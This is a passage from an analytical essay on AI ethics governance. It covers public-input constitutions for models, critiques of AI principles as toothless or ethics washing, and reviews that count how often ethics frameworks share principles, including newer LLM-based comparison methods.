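Solidarity, the principle closest to Ubuntu, did badly in the choice experiment. This is weak evidence against relational ethics, because the experiment had no African sample and asked people to choose as individual consumers.

### Turning public input into a model's rules

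Surveys and consultations produce lists of priorities, but a developer needs rules that a model can follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried to get from one to the other in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). A constitution here is a written list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training. Anthropic's staff had written the existing one, partly from sources like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experiment went roughly like this:

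1. The team recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population in age, gender, income and region.
2. The participants used Polis, an online tool for large discussions. They saw short statements about how an AI should behave and voted to agree, disagree or pass. The team supplied 21 statements to begin with, and participants added 1,127 of their own.
3. Moderators removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant or duplicates.
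4. Software grouped participants by how they had voted and found two main groups. The team kept statements that had strong support in both.
5. The team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between answers. A statement that AI should be impartial might become "choose the more impartial response".
6. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, and compared them.

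About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than bad behaviour to avoid. Models trained on the two constitutions did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, such as age and disability.

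The experiment shows that a company can train a model on public input without making it less capable. But it compared only two constitutions, whose wording differed in many ways, so it does not establish that public input generally reduces bias.

OpenAI tried a different method in *Collective Alignment* (2025), starting from the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from various countries ranked several possible answers to questions on contested subjects and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Where the rankings differed, the company looked for changes to the document that would bring it closer to what people preferred.

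People mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and rejected others. For instance, it declined to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of large-scale persuasion. That was probably wise, but it also means the public's role was advisory.

Ranking answers reveals disagreements that voting on principles can miss. For example, two people who both support "impartiality" may want different answers to a question about abortion. But somebody must then work out which general rule explains the rankings, and several rules may fit equally well.

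### Who takes part and whose answers count

A sample of 1,000 people can represent the United States reasonably well on a simple question, but it cannot represent the world in any detail. A random sample of that size from about eight billion people would include, on average, two from a country of 16 million. An online vote would also exclude the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Organisers can pay participants, translate the material and hold meetings in person, as citizens' assemblies often do. Defenders can also point out that 1,000 people from many countries represent the world much better than a committee of engineers in one city.

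Even with a perfect sample, combining the answers is difficult. Imagine that three people rank three values:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | privacy | safety | transparency |
| Ben | safety | transparency | privacy |
| Chidi | transparency | privacy | safety |

Two of the three prefer privacy to safety, two prefer safety to transparency, and two prefer transparency to privacy, so majority voting produces no winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet a few modest conditions, such as not letting one person dictate the result.

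Polis avoids rankings and looks for statements that different groups accept, which is a little like looking for an overlapping consensus. It does this by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction when few people have voted. Suppose one group has 700 people and another has 300:

- 95% of the larger group and 35% of the smaller one agree with statement A. Overall support is 77%, and the score is 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.33.
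- 75% of each group agrees with statement B. Overall support is 75%, and the score is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56.

Statement B wins despite having slightly less support overall, so a large group cannot simply outvote a smaller one. However, the method leaves out whatever divides people. In the Anthropic experiment, the groups disagreed about whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, and the public constitution did not settle this. A chatbot will still get questions that depend on it, and the developer's other choices will determine the answers. Developers could address this by letting models behave differently for different communities, though that would bring back the question of who speaks for each community.

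The score also protects only minorities that the software detects. If 50 people in the group of 700 reject a statement and all the other participants accept it, the score is still about 0.93. Those 50 people might be the only ones the rule would harm. They might all be deaf, for example, but the software would not detect this because it groups people by their votes across all the statements.

Supporters can answer that public input should operate within limits set by human rights, so that no vote can remove a minority's basic protections. That is sensible, but lawyers and judges would then decide where the limits lie, so supporters could no longer claim that values are shared only when the public has chosen them. Consultation can still draw attention to minorities whom experts have neglected. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the public experiment, on respecting disability rights,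 to Claude's actual constitution.

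## The case that principles cannot guide conduct

Sceptics think it matters little whether governments, standards committees or members of the public write the list of values for AI, because a principle like "AI should be fair" does not tell developers what to do and nobody enforces it. If they are right, the OECD's and UNESCO's principles have done little to change AI systems.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

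AI principles closely resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respect patients' autonomy, avoid harm, do good and act justly. Those principles have had a real influence on doctors, so one might hope for the same in AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, replies that medicine had institutions to make its principles work and that AI development lacks them. His argument runs roughly like this:

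1. A principle that everybody can accept has to be abstract, so people can specify it in conflicting ways.
2. Agreement on the principle does not justify any particular specification. Each step towards a requirement needs its own justification.
3. Developers therefore make the choice, usually under pressure from an employer to cut costs and work quickly.
4. Little happens to developers who choose the cheapest interpretation.
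5. So a company's adoption of a principle gives the public little reason to expect better conduct.

The first two steps are hard to dispute and fit van de Poel's point that nobody can deduce a requirement from a value. The next two depend on how the industry works, which can change. Mittelstadt named four things that medicine had and AI development lacked in 2019.

One difference Mittelstadt identifies is that medicine has a common aim, backed by a duty to the patient, which AI development lacks. Doctors are supposed to put the patient's interests first, while a company's main duties are to its shareholders. He concedes that hospitals also have to watch their budgets, but he thinks strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to do so. This difference largely remains in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance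 profit against a public purpose, but users cannot sue to enforce that duty. The gap matters more when a patient asks a chatbot at home than in the hospital example, where a doctor who owes her loyalty stands between her and the software.

Medicine also had a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, mainly told doctors to do good as they saw it, and respect for patients' own choices came later. Abuses prompted some of the largest changes. Nazi experiments led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, led to a 1974 federal law on research. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines and may never meet anyone their systems harm.

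AI developers have acquired some shared habits since 2019, when researchers proposed model cards, which US federal agencies now request from vendors along with other documents. Documenting a model this way is a professional norm of a kind, but it covers paperwork and gives little guidance on what a good developer would refuse to build.

Third, there was no proven way to turn principles into practice. Researchers had developed methods for bringing values into design, but had tried them mostly in universities and struggled to tell how far a finished product reflected a value. Many methods now exist, including the Council of Europe's HUDERIA and China's test for 31 risks, but there is still little proof that they work.

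In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) argues that even the EU AI Act and NIST's framework often lack enforceable controls covering a system's whole life. That is a little unfair to the Act, which carries large fines, but its technical details do await the delayed standards. Catapang proposes three "gates" at each stage of development, covering performance and safety, legal and procedural duties, and carbon and water use. A model that missed a threshold could not advance to the next stage. Catapang has published a plan for evaluating the gates but no results, so nobody yet knows whether they would prevent harm.

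Accountability, the last of the four, has changed most. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, and her patients can sue. In 2019 a software engineer who broke a professional code risked, at worst, expulsion from an association that he didn't need to belong to. European regulators can now fine companies for using AI in prohibited ways, and an EU directive makes producers liable for harm from defective software sold after 9 December 2026. However, the EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems, and developers in most countries still don't need a licence. Mittelstadt suggested licensing those who build high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He also wanted AI ethics to address companies as well as individual developers, and the EU has done more about that than about licensing.

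Mittelstadt's argument is therefore weaker in the EU than it was in 2019, but only because lawmakers added what he said principles lacked. It remains strong wherever companies still choose their own principles and check their own compliance.

### Munn's three charges

The media scholar Luke Munn goes further. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless.

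He argues that the principles are meaningless because companies can define the words to suit products they have already planned. Even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. He also calls the principles isolated, because the technology industry and the degree courses that supply its staff mostly ignore ethics. As evidence he cites discrimination in technology companies and a survey of more than 200 women in Silicon Valley, 60% of whom reported unwanted sexual advances. The survey is a serious finding about the workplace but only indirect evidence about the products. Finally, he calls the principles toothless because breaking them carries no penalty. Thilo Hagendorff had made the same complaint after reviewing 22 guidelines. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects but gave it no power to stop them. The company disbanded the council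 within two weeks.

The criticism that principles are meaningless calls for a different remedy than the criticism that they lack penalties. Fining a company for unfairness would be arbitrary if "fairness" meant nothing, but it would help if the word only lacked a penalty. The EU's experience with human oversight suggests that the second criticism is more accurate, because lawmakers gave a vague principle a narrower meaning and then attached penalties to it.

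Munn also claims that principles are dangerous because they use up money and expertise that better projects need, but he gives no figures. The lawyers and philosophers on an ethics committee might not have audited software otherwise, and a published principle may create demand for audits.

Munn would prefer broader work on who holds power over AI and whom it harms, and narrower work such as testing facial analysis on datasets balanced by gender and skin type. But anyone who balances a dataset this way has already decided which groups matter for fairness. That is a small case of turning a principle into a technical requirement, which Munn elsewhere says may be impossible.

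### Ethics washing: motive and effect

Ethics washing means appearing to take an ethical worry seriously without doing much about it. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) compares it to getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, defines it as treating ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

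*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) gives an early example. On a conference panel, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the fact that DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner also criticised the European Commission for planning ethics guidelines based on fundamental rights when it could have enforced those rights. He feared that the Commission would act only after companies had violated them often and publicly.

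The accusation combines a claim about motive, that companies publish principles to avoid regulation, with a claim about effect, that the principles delay regulation or reassure people who ought to be worried. Either can be true without the other. A minister might decide that no law is necessary because a company has sincerely adopted a code, and employees might hold a company to a code that its executives adopted cynically.

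Google published AI principles in 2018 after its staff protested against a military contract, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The pledge may have restrained the company for nearly seven years, but executives could drop it whenever they wanted.

Wagner's fear about the Commission was mostly wrong. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years after its expert group published the guidelines. This is evidence against the claim that ethics replaces law, though the law might have come sooner without the guidelines.

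Wagner offers six minimum criteria for serious ethical commitments, and none of them requires knowing anybody's motives:

- the organisation involves everyone relevant early and regularly
- somebody outside the organisation can oversee it independently
- it makes decisions transparently and explains them
- it keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing those values over others
- it does not use ethics as a substitute for human rights
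- it explains how its commitments relate to the law, including what happens if they conflict

These are useful, but none requires anyone to have the power to stop a project. Google's council might have met the oversight criterion.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against the opposite error of dismissing moral philosophy as public relations. She argues that people need moral reasoning to compare policies, including the regulation that critics prefer. Green (2021) makes the related point that the real dispute is over what ethics requires and who gets to define it.

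### Replies from the defenders

Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI governance, accepts that principles cannot govern AI by themselves but thinks they are useful as a starting point for more precise rules and as an influence on professional culture. People in medicine once assumed that the doctor knew best, and the principle of patient autonomy helped to change that. Rules cannot cover every situation, so a doctor's attitude matters. One who believes in autonomy will make sure that her patient understands the options, while one who does not may just get a consent form signed.

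This is plausible, but medical schools and professional bodies spent decades passing those attitudes on, and AI development has no close equivalent. Seger also says that putting principles on the wall will not change a culture, so she and Mittelstadt disagree less than it first appears. Both want binding rules, but she expects the rules to work better when developers already believe in the values behind them.

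The philosopher Björn Lundgren replies to Munn that ethical guidelines are in their "methodological adolescence" and that Munn has picked out the bad ones. Lundgren points to a set with more than 70 requirements, one of which is that developers should balance a system's explainability against its performance according to context. Accuracy may matter more in health care, for example, and explanations more in policing. He also thinks some vagueness is useful. An imperfect fraud detector cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness if fraud is more common in one group than another, so a guideline can state the general value and require the developer to choose a definition and publish it.

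Lundgren considers a requirement specific enough if a person can tell whether a developer has met it. One of his examples requires developers to describe a system's limits in a "clear, understandable, and proactive manner". He thinks a reasonable person could judge whether a developer has done this, but reasonable people might well disagree about the same description.

Lundgren compares guidelines to the CE mark, which manufacturers can often put on their own products to declare that they meet EU rules. The comparison partly supports the sceptics, because national authorities can take a falsely marked product off the market. Lundgren agrees that guidelines alone lack this kind of enforcement, but thinks that law or binding company declarations should provide it.

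Another reply is that medicine's principles were also vague until institutions specified them. The Belmont Report of 1978 told American researchers to show "respect for persons", which is no clearer than most AI principles. Informed consent was the norm that followed. Federal regulations in 1981 then listed what researchers must tell participants, including the risks and their right to withdraw, and review boards checked the plans before a study began. The World Economic Forum recommends the same sequence of value, norm, requirement and validation for AI.

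The order of events is less encouraging for AI. In 1974, Congress created the commission that wrote the report and required review boards at many institutions, before the commission had published its principles. Most AI companies, by contrast, wrote their principles before anyone had the power to check them. Medicine's success was also incomplete. In 1990 the philosophers Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert complained that its principles were at best checklists of things to remember.

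### Whether trade-offs are the mistake

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, blame the gap between principles and practice on something else. They think companies are wrong to treat business value and responsibility as a trade-off to optimise. A company that does this chooses whichever option scores highest on

λV − (1 − λ)R

where V is the value to the business, R is the risk of harm, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the company cares about value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unrestricted chatbot has a value of 10 and a risk of 8, and a restricted one has a value of 6 and a risk of 2. With λ at 0.5, the restricted version wins by 2 to 1. With λ at 0.7, the unrestricted version wins by 4.6 to 3.6.

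Jafari and colleagues argue that technology, law and competition keep changing while companies respond late, so a company is always optimising for past conditions. They would treat the conflict as a paradox, meaning a lasting tension between two connected aims. A company can accept the tension, emphasise each aim at different times, look for a design that serves both, or set different priorities for different uses. A hospital, for instance, might control its diagnostic system strictly and its appointment software lightly.

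The formal argument is weak. The paper calls the tension persistent because no option has both the highest value and the lowest risk, but that is true of any ordinary trade-off. Its equation for how the tension grows multiplies terms that cannot be negative, so it largely assumes the result. Responding late would also hurt a company that used one of the paper's four strategies. Twelve experts rated the framework favourably, but that does not show that companies using it behave better.

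They are right that a company cannot settle these questions once and then forget them. But a better objection to the formula is that it lets a large enough profit outweigh any harm. Gabriel had a similar worry about reconciling rights with systems that maximise. The four paradox strategies do not solve this problem either, because a company could use them all and still violate someone's rights in a way that a red line would forbid.

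### What evidence could decide

Some of the dispute is moral, and no study will settle it. This includes whether developers owe users the loyalty that doctors owe patients, which definition of fairness a benefits office should use, and whether profit can ever justify violating a right. Other parts are empirical:

- **Whether principles change decisions.** Researchers could compare similar teams with and without principles, and with and without penalties. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which codes reduced unethical behaviour only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. The sceptics' case would be weaker if companies regularly gave up profitable products because of a voluntary principle.
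- **Whether requirements are clear enough to check.** Several auditors could separately apply Lundgren's requirements to the same system. If they mostly agreed, the charge of meaninglessness would fail for those requirements.
- **Whether principles delay laws.** Lobbying records could show how often companies cite their principles as a reason not to legislate, and whether lawmakers then drop or weaken bills. Evidence about motive would have to come from internal documents or former employees.
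- **Whether principles take resources from better work.** Company budgets and staff records could show whether spending on audits falls when spending on principles rises, as Munn would expect, or whether the two rise together.
- **Whether principles make rules work better.** When a new law takes effect, researchers could check whether developers who already accept its values comply more fully than those who don't, as Seger predicts.

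## Do the frameworks agree? Reviews that code documents by hand

Mittelstadt argued that people can agree on AI principles only because the principles are so abstract. He assumed that the frameworks contain much the same principles, and supporters of the OECD's and UNESCO's lists hope this is true. Jessica Fjeld, a lawyer at Harvard University, told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that in early 2018 she seemed to hear about a new set of AI principles every other day. She noticed some "recurring vocabulary" but could not tell how similar the documents were.

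Fjeld and several other researchers used content analysis to study whether the frameworks agree. They read the documents, assigned passages to categories called codes, and counted how many documents contained each code.

### How a scoping review works

A scoping review maps what people have published on a subject without judging whether they are right. The best-known one on AI principles is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Carroll and colleagues later took the eleven principles for their choice experiment from it. The work went roughly like this:

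1. **Search.** No database covers ethics guidelines, so the researchers began with four web pages that collect links to them, which gave 27 usable documents. They then typed six phrases, such as "ethical AI", into Google, after logging out and erasing their cookies so that their own history would not affect the results. Going through up to 200 results for each phrase gave 28 more. They found 17 by following references, and another 12 by watching for new documents until 23 April 2019. The total was 84.
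2. **Inclusion rules.** A document had to come from an institution, concern AI, and take a moral position on what somebody should do. It also had to be in English, French, German, Greek or Italian, the languages the researchers spoke. They excluded laws, official technical standards and academic articles.
3. **Coding.** One researcher tagged every relevant passage, making up codes as the text required. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles.
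4. **Merging.** Two researchers grouped these codes into 13 categories with the help of moral philosophy. They then folded two of the categories into others, leaving eleven.
5. **Counting.** A document counts once towards a category if it contains any of that category's codes, whether in one sentence or a whole chapter.

The results were:

| Principle | Documents out of 84 | Share |
|---|---|---|
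| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% |
| Trust | 28 | 33% |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, but the first five each appear in more than half. Jobin and colleagues call this an emerging convergence.

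Each of the five principles appears in most of the documents, but the counts do not show how many documents contain all five. Transparency is missing from 11 documents, justice from 16, non-maleficence and responsibility from 24 each, and privacy from 37. These gaps add up to 112, more than the number of documents, so every document could lack at least one of the five. That is very unlikely, because the gaps probably cluster in short or specialised documents, but the documents containing all five could still be a minority.

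### How merging produces agreement

The "justice and fairness" category combines 16 codes. They include non-discrimination, equality, diversity, accessibility, consistency, remedy, redress, and the ability to challenge a decision.

Suppose one framework requires a city to test whether its fraud-detection system flags one ethnic group more often than others, and another requires the city to let anyone who is flagged appeal. Both frameworks count towards justice and fairness, but they have no requirement in common, so a city could pass the bias test and still give the people it flags no way to appeal.

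Merging different requirements under one label can make agreement look much wider than it is. For example, four of ten frameworks might require bias tests, another three a right of appeal, and the last three software that people with disabilities can use. No requirement appears in more than four frameworks, but a review that codes all three requirements as "justice" would count all ten frameworks as agreeing.

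A review has to merge some terms. Counting the near-synonyms "explainability", "explicability" and "interpretability" separately would create disagreement where there is little. It is also reasonable to group bias tests with appeals, because both protect people from unfair decisions. In van de Poel's values hierarchy, the two frameworks share a value but differ in their norms. The review therefore measures agreement near the top of the hierarchy, where one would expect the most.

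Merging related terms can also hide which organizations favor which terms. Jobin and colleagues noticed that private companies wrote about fairness and bias much more often than about discrimination, a difference that the total of 68 does not show. One possible explanation is that discrimination is a legal term and companies can be sued for it, while bias sounds like a fault that an engineer can fix.

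Two people may also code the same passage differently. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the coders' rate of agreement for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented example, two coders each find transparency in 73 of the 84 documents and make the same decision on 74, which is 88% agreement. But because both apply the label to nearly every document, they would agree about 77% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.48, which is only moderate. Jobin and colleagues describe checks for consistency but do not report such a figure.

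### Why the other lists differ

Other reviewers read many of the same documents and came up with lists of five, eight, 17 and 22 items. They used different starting categories, samples and thresholds for counting a mention.

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, took their categories mostly from medical ethics. They compared 47 principles from six sets, including the Asilomar principles and the Montreal Declaration. They found that the four principles of medical ethics covered most of the 47, and they added a fifth, explicability, which means both that people can understand how a system works and that someone is accountable for it. Floridi and Cowls presented the same five principles in a 2019 paper.

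This scheme combines transparency and accountability, which the review of 84 documents lists separately. It also includes privacy under non-maleficence. The list is shorter because its categories are broader, so its length is not evidence that the six documents agree more closely.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, chose documents that he considered influential in the international debate. He left out most company policies and most documents about a single country, but kept the EU's, a report from the Obama administration and the Beijing AI Principles. His preprint covers 21 documents, but Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, and others who cite the published version give the number as 22. Hagendorff counted an issue only if a document discussed it in at least one paragraph, except where the whole document consisted of brief mentions.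 He listed 22 issues without trying to reduce them to a few principles, so his list includes practical matters such as research funding and protection for whistleblowers.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and grouped their principles into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and promotion of human values.

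The largest of these reviews, *Worldwide AI ethics*, is by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023). They combined two existing collections, removed duplicates and searched for more documents, ending with 200 from 37 countries. Team members each coded a share of the documents, starting from a list of principles taken from earlier reviews. One person then checked all the results to make the coding consistent. They kept a category if more than ten documents mentioned it and it would not fit into another category without redefining that category. This left 17 principles, including some missing from the earlier lists, such as children's rights, labour rights and truthfulness.

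Three of the reviews can be compared directly. The shares for Fjeld's review are those that Corrêa and colleagues report:

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (21) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness or justice | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Transparency | 87% | 71% | 94% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 81% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 81% | 97% |
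| Sustainability | 17% | 71% | not a separate theme |
| Solidarity | 7% | 48% | not a separate theme |

The gap for privacy probably comes mostly from the samples. The 84 documents include guidelines on driverless cars, radiology and work, and a guideline on one subject is less likely to cover every principle. The other two reviewers preferred general documents. Corrêa and colleagues found 137 descriptions of privacy in the collection of 200 documents, which would mean 69% of the documents mention it if each description came from a different one.

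The gaps for solidarity and sustainability come largely from merged categories. Hagendorff grouped solidarity with inclusion, which Jobin and her colleagues counted under justice. He also combined sustainability with well-being and the common good. The right to appeal falls under justice in Jobin's scheme but under accountability in Fjeld's. A reader who saw only the headings might mistake these differences in grouping for a new interest in solidarity.

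Reviewers' judgement also affects which topics they report as missing. Hagendorff reported that none of his documents discussed existential threats from AI, but his sample included the Asilomar principles, one of which calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". That principle is only one sentence long, but the whole Asilomar document is a list of single sentences, so by his own rule it should probably have counted.

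### Whose documents, and how much each one counts

The review of 84 documents has "global landscape" in its title, but 40% of the documents come from the United States and the United Kingdom. None comes from a Chinese, African or South American body, although international organisations with members there did issue some. The review is the most frequently cited evidence of agreement, but its search predates the main intergovernmental lists. The search ended a month before the OECD adopted its principles and more than two years before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation.

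Corrêa and colleagues found seven documents from Latin America by including Portuguese and Spanish. They also had 11 from China but only one from Africa, compared with 58 from the United States. They suspect that their method missed many documents, because a country may express its values in a data protection law or a national strategy without publishing anything called a guideline. Nobody on the team read Chinese documents in the original, so the sample contains only those available in one of the review's five languages, and governments and companies are more likely to translate what they want foreigners to read.

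Specialised reviews have a similar problem. *AI Through Ethical Lenses*, a 2024 study of guidelines on AI in health care, found eight that met its criteria. Two came from intergovernmental organisations and the other six from high-income countries.

Iluobe and Selvan's 2026 review of African strategies, also done by hand, fills part of the gap. Development dominates those strategies but is not a separate category in Jobin's list or Corrêa's. Reviewers who started with African documents might well have produced different categories.

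Counting also gives every document the same weight. In Hagendorff's sample, Microsoft's principles (75 words) count as much as the IEEE's guidelines (108,092 words). The review of 84 documents excluded legislation, so a treaty would not have counted. Corrêa's team included binding rules, but their totals give a law that can stop a company from selling a product the same weight as a company's web page.

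Some organisations have more than one document among the 84. The AI Now Institute has three annual reports, and the IEEE has two versions of its guidelines. The 84 also include *AI4People* and all six documents it summarised, so principles from those six can be counted twice.

The counts are a poor guide to importance, too. Dignity appears in only 13 of the 84 documents, but it comes first among the Council of Europe treaty's principles and is part of the first of UNESCO's four values. Transparency has the highest count, though Jobin and colleagues mention the view that it is not an ethical principle in itself and only makes other principles easier to follow. To explain the ranking, Hagendorff observes that the most common issues, such as privacy, fairness and accountability, are those for which engineers have or could develop technical fixes. Authors may repeat these principles because they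 know how to act on them.

The ranking also changes over time. In the 2014 documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected, transparency was not among the ten most common principles, but by 2018 it was first. They suggest that scandals may explain some of these shifts. For example, Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data for political advertising became widely known in 2018. The early samples are small, so the ranking for 2014 may not mean much. Even if the change is real, it probably doesn't show that transparency became more valuable in those four years.

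### Shared words or shared meaning

People who believe in real convergence can point out that privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability rank high in all four of the reviews that count documents, although the reviewers used different samples and rules. Corrêa and colleagues also found that the five most common principles are the same in Europe and North America. Four of those five are also among the top five in Asia, where beneficence (74%) replaces accountability (70%). If the agreement came only from one team's categories or one region's documents, it should not have held across these comparisons.

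*Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (Corrêa, Santos and colleagues, 2024) refers to an "apparent broad consensus" on the values relevant to AI. It describes the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi as optimistic that convergence on principles could lead to better regulation, as in other areas of applied ethics.

The repetition is weaker evidence than it looks because neither the documents nor the reviews are independent. Floridi and several of his *AI4People* co-authors also sat on the EU expert group, whose four principles closely match four of theirs. Hagendorff and Jobin's team each then counted both documents. Corrêa's team started with codes from the earlier reviews, so it was likely to find similar principles. One person's idea can look like a worldwide consensus after it has passed through a committee, a guideline and three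 reviews.

A deeper objection is that people use the same words for different things. The reviewers themselves found many examples:

- **Fairness.** Corrêa and colleagues quote one document in which fairness means that AI should provide opportunities for everyone, and another in which it means that AI should not cause unjust harm. A system that helped nobody and harmed nobody would be fair only in the second sense.
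- **Transparency.** Some of the documents in Jobin's review ask developers to disclose their source code, and others ask for the system's limitations, its likely impact, or who is investing in it.
- **Responsibility.** The people who must answer for AI include developers, designers, institutions and whole industries. The documents also conflict on whether an AI system itself can be accountable.
- **Beneficence.** The intended beneficiaries range from a company's customers to "all sentient creatures".
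- **Privacy.** Fjeld's review contrasts a Chinese white paper with an Indian discussion paper. In Corrêa's summary, the Chinese paper allows AI to gather more information than people consented to share, while the Indian one wants the public to understand enough to give real consent.

Different kinds of organisation also emphasise different principles. In Corrêa and colleagues' 200 documents, the most frequently mentioned principle was transparency among governments (89.5%), reliability among companies (87.5%) and fairness among civil society groups (88.2%). Each group may mention the others' top principles nearly as often, but the pattern is consistent with organisations choosing principles that serve their interests. A company has commercial reasons to make its product reliable, whereas fairness may require it to give up customers or revenue.

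Not all of these differences are disagreements. A developer can publish both a system's limitations and its likely impact, and a city can test for bias and also hear appeals. Supporters of common principles would expect such variety. The conflict over responsibility is more serious, since a framework that holds only humans accountable is incompatible with one that lets a company blame its software. Jobin and colleagues also describe a conflict between reducing bias, which may require larger and more varied datasets, and giving people more control over their data, which is hard to reconcile with collecting them. Frameworks that list both fairness and privacy do not usually specify which should take priority.

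The published counts cannot show which kind of difference is more common, because the reviewers counted principles but gave only examples of conflicts. The counts do show that people who write frameworks largely agree on which subjects to cover. A regulator can use that agreement to draw up questions for developers, who can no longer plausibly claim they weren't expected to consider subjects such as privacy. The agreement is much less help to a developer who needs to know which answers would be acceptable.

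A better test would count norms and requirements. Reviewers could code the right to appeal, bias testing and disclosure of training data separately, then report how many frameworks demand each one and how many contradict it. They could also ask several people to decide the same case, such as the daughter who asks to see her father's diagnosis first, each using a different framework. If they reached the same decision, the frameworks would agree on more than wording. Corrêa's team has published its dataset, including the wording each document uses for each principle, so other researchers could already start on the coding. Coding 200 documents in this much detail by hand would take a very long time, which is one reason researchers have begun to use software and language models for the comparison.

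## Comparing frameworks with language models and scorecards

Three papers published in 2026 propose ways to compare frameworks faster or more repeatably than by coding them by hand. In one, language models judge how similar two documents are. In another, software scores a bill against a list of policy goals. The third gives human evaluators a scorecard for all of a country's AI rules. All three methods cover what documents tell people to do, as well as which values they name.

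### AGORA, a library of AI rules

One common source of documents is AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs with Purdue University. It held several hundred laws, standards and policies when it opened in July 2024 and over 1,000 by April 2026, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

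According to *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024), one annotator reads each document in full and decides which of 77 codes apply, and a second annotator checks the result. The codes cover risks, harms, strategies for addressing them, incentives to comply, and sectors such as transport. Many are closer to norms than to values, so a researcher can find, for example, every document that deals with evaluating AI systems, not only those that mention safety. But the evaluation code applies whether a document requires evaluation or merely encourages it.

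AGORA consists mostly of recent American documents, many of them bills that never became law. It also leaves out general laws that predate modern AI, so it would not contain the European Convention on Human Rights, which Dutch judges used to stop the SyRI fraud-detection system. Its records can also go out of date. One entry covers a draft generative AI standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration. The entry uses text collected in December 2024 and lists the draft as not yet enacted, although the final standard has been in force since November 2025.

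### Comparing documents in pairs

Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, compared a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other documents. These included President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, President Trump's 2025 Action Plan, South Korea's AI law and a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The method has three steps:

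1. A language model, ChatGPT-5.2, extracts "activities" from each document, meaning things that a particular actor does, and quotes the supporting passage. It files each activity under exactly one of 15 categories, such as data quality or information sharing.
2. Another model summarises what each document says in a category and describes the differences.
3. That model gives the pair a similarity score from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). If either document has nothing in the category, the score is 0.

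Five models from different companies did the second and third steps separately, with the same instructions.

For example, according to the British agenda, the institute turns research findings into "best practices, standards, and protocols" and tries to unite developers and international actors around them. ChatGPT put this passage in the category "advocating for policy and governance frameworks". The five models then compared everything the agenda had in that category with everything in Biden's executive order. As a check, three AI safety researchers read the extracted activities and the summaries and gave their own scores of 0, 1 and 1, meaning they saw almost no overlap between the two documents on this subject.

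That result depends on which category the passage was filed under. The passage begins with the words "International protocols", so it would fit the category for international cooperation at least as well. The researchers could not correct this because they scored the model's extracts and did not code the documents from scratch. Semitsu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the extraction step, so an activity that ChatGPT invented could have affected the final score.

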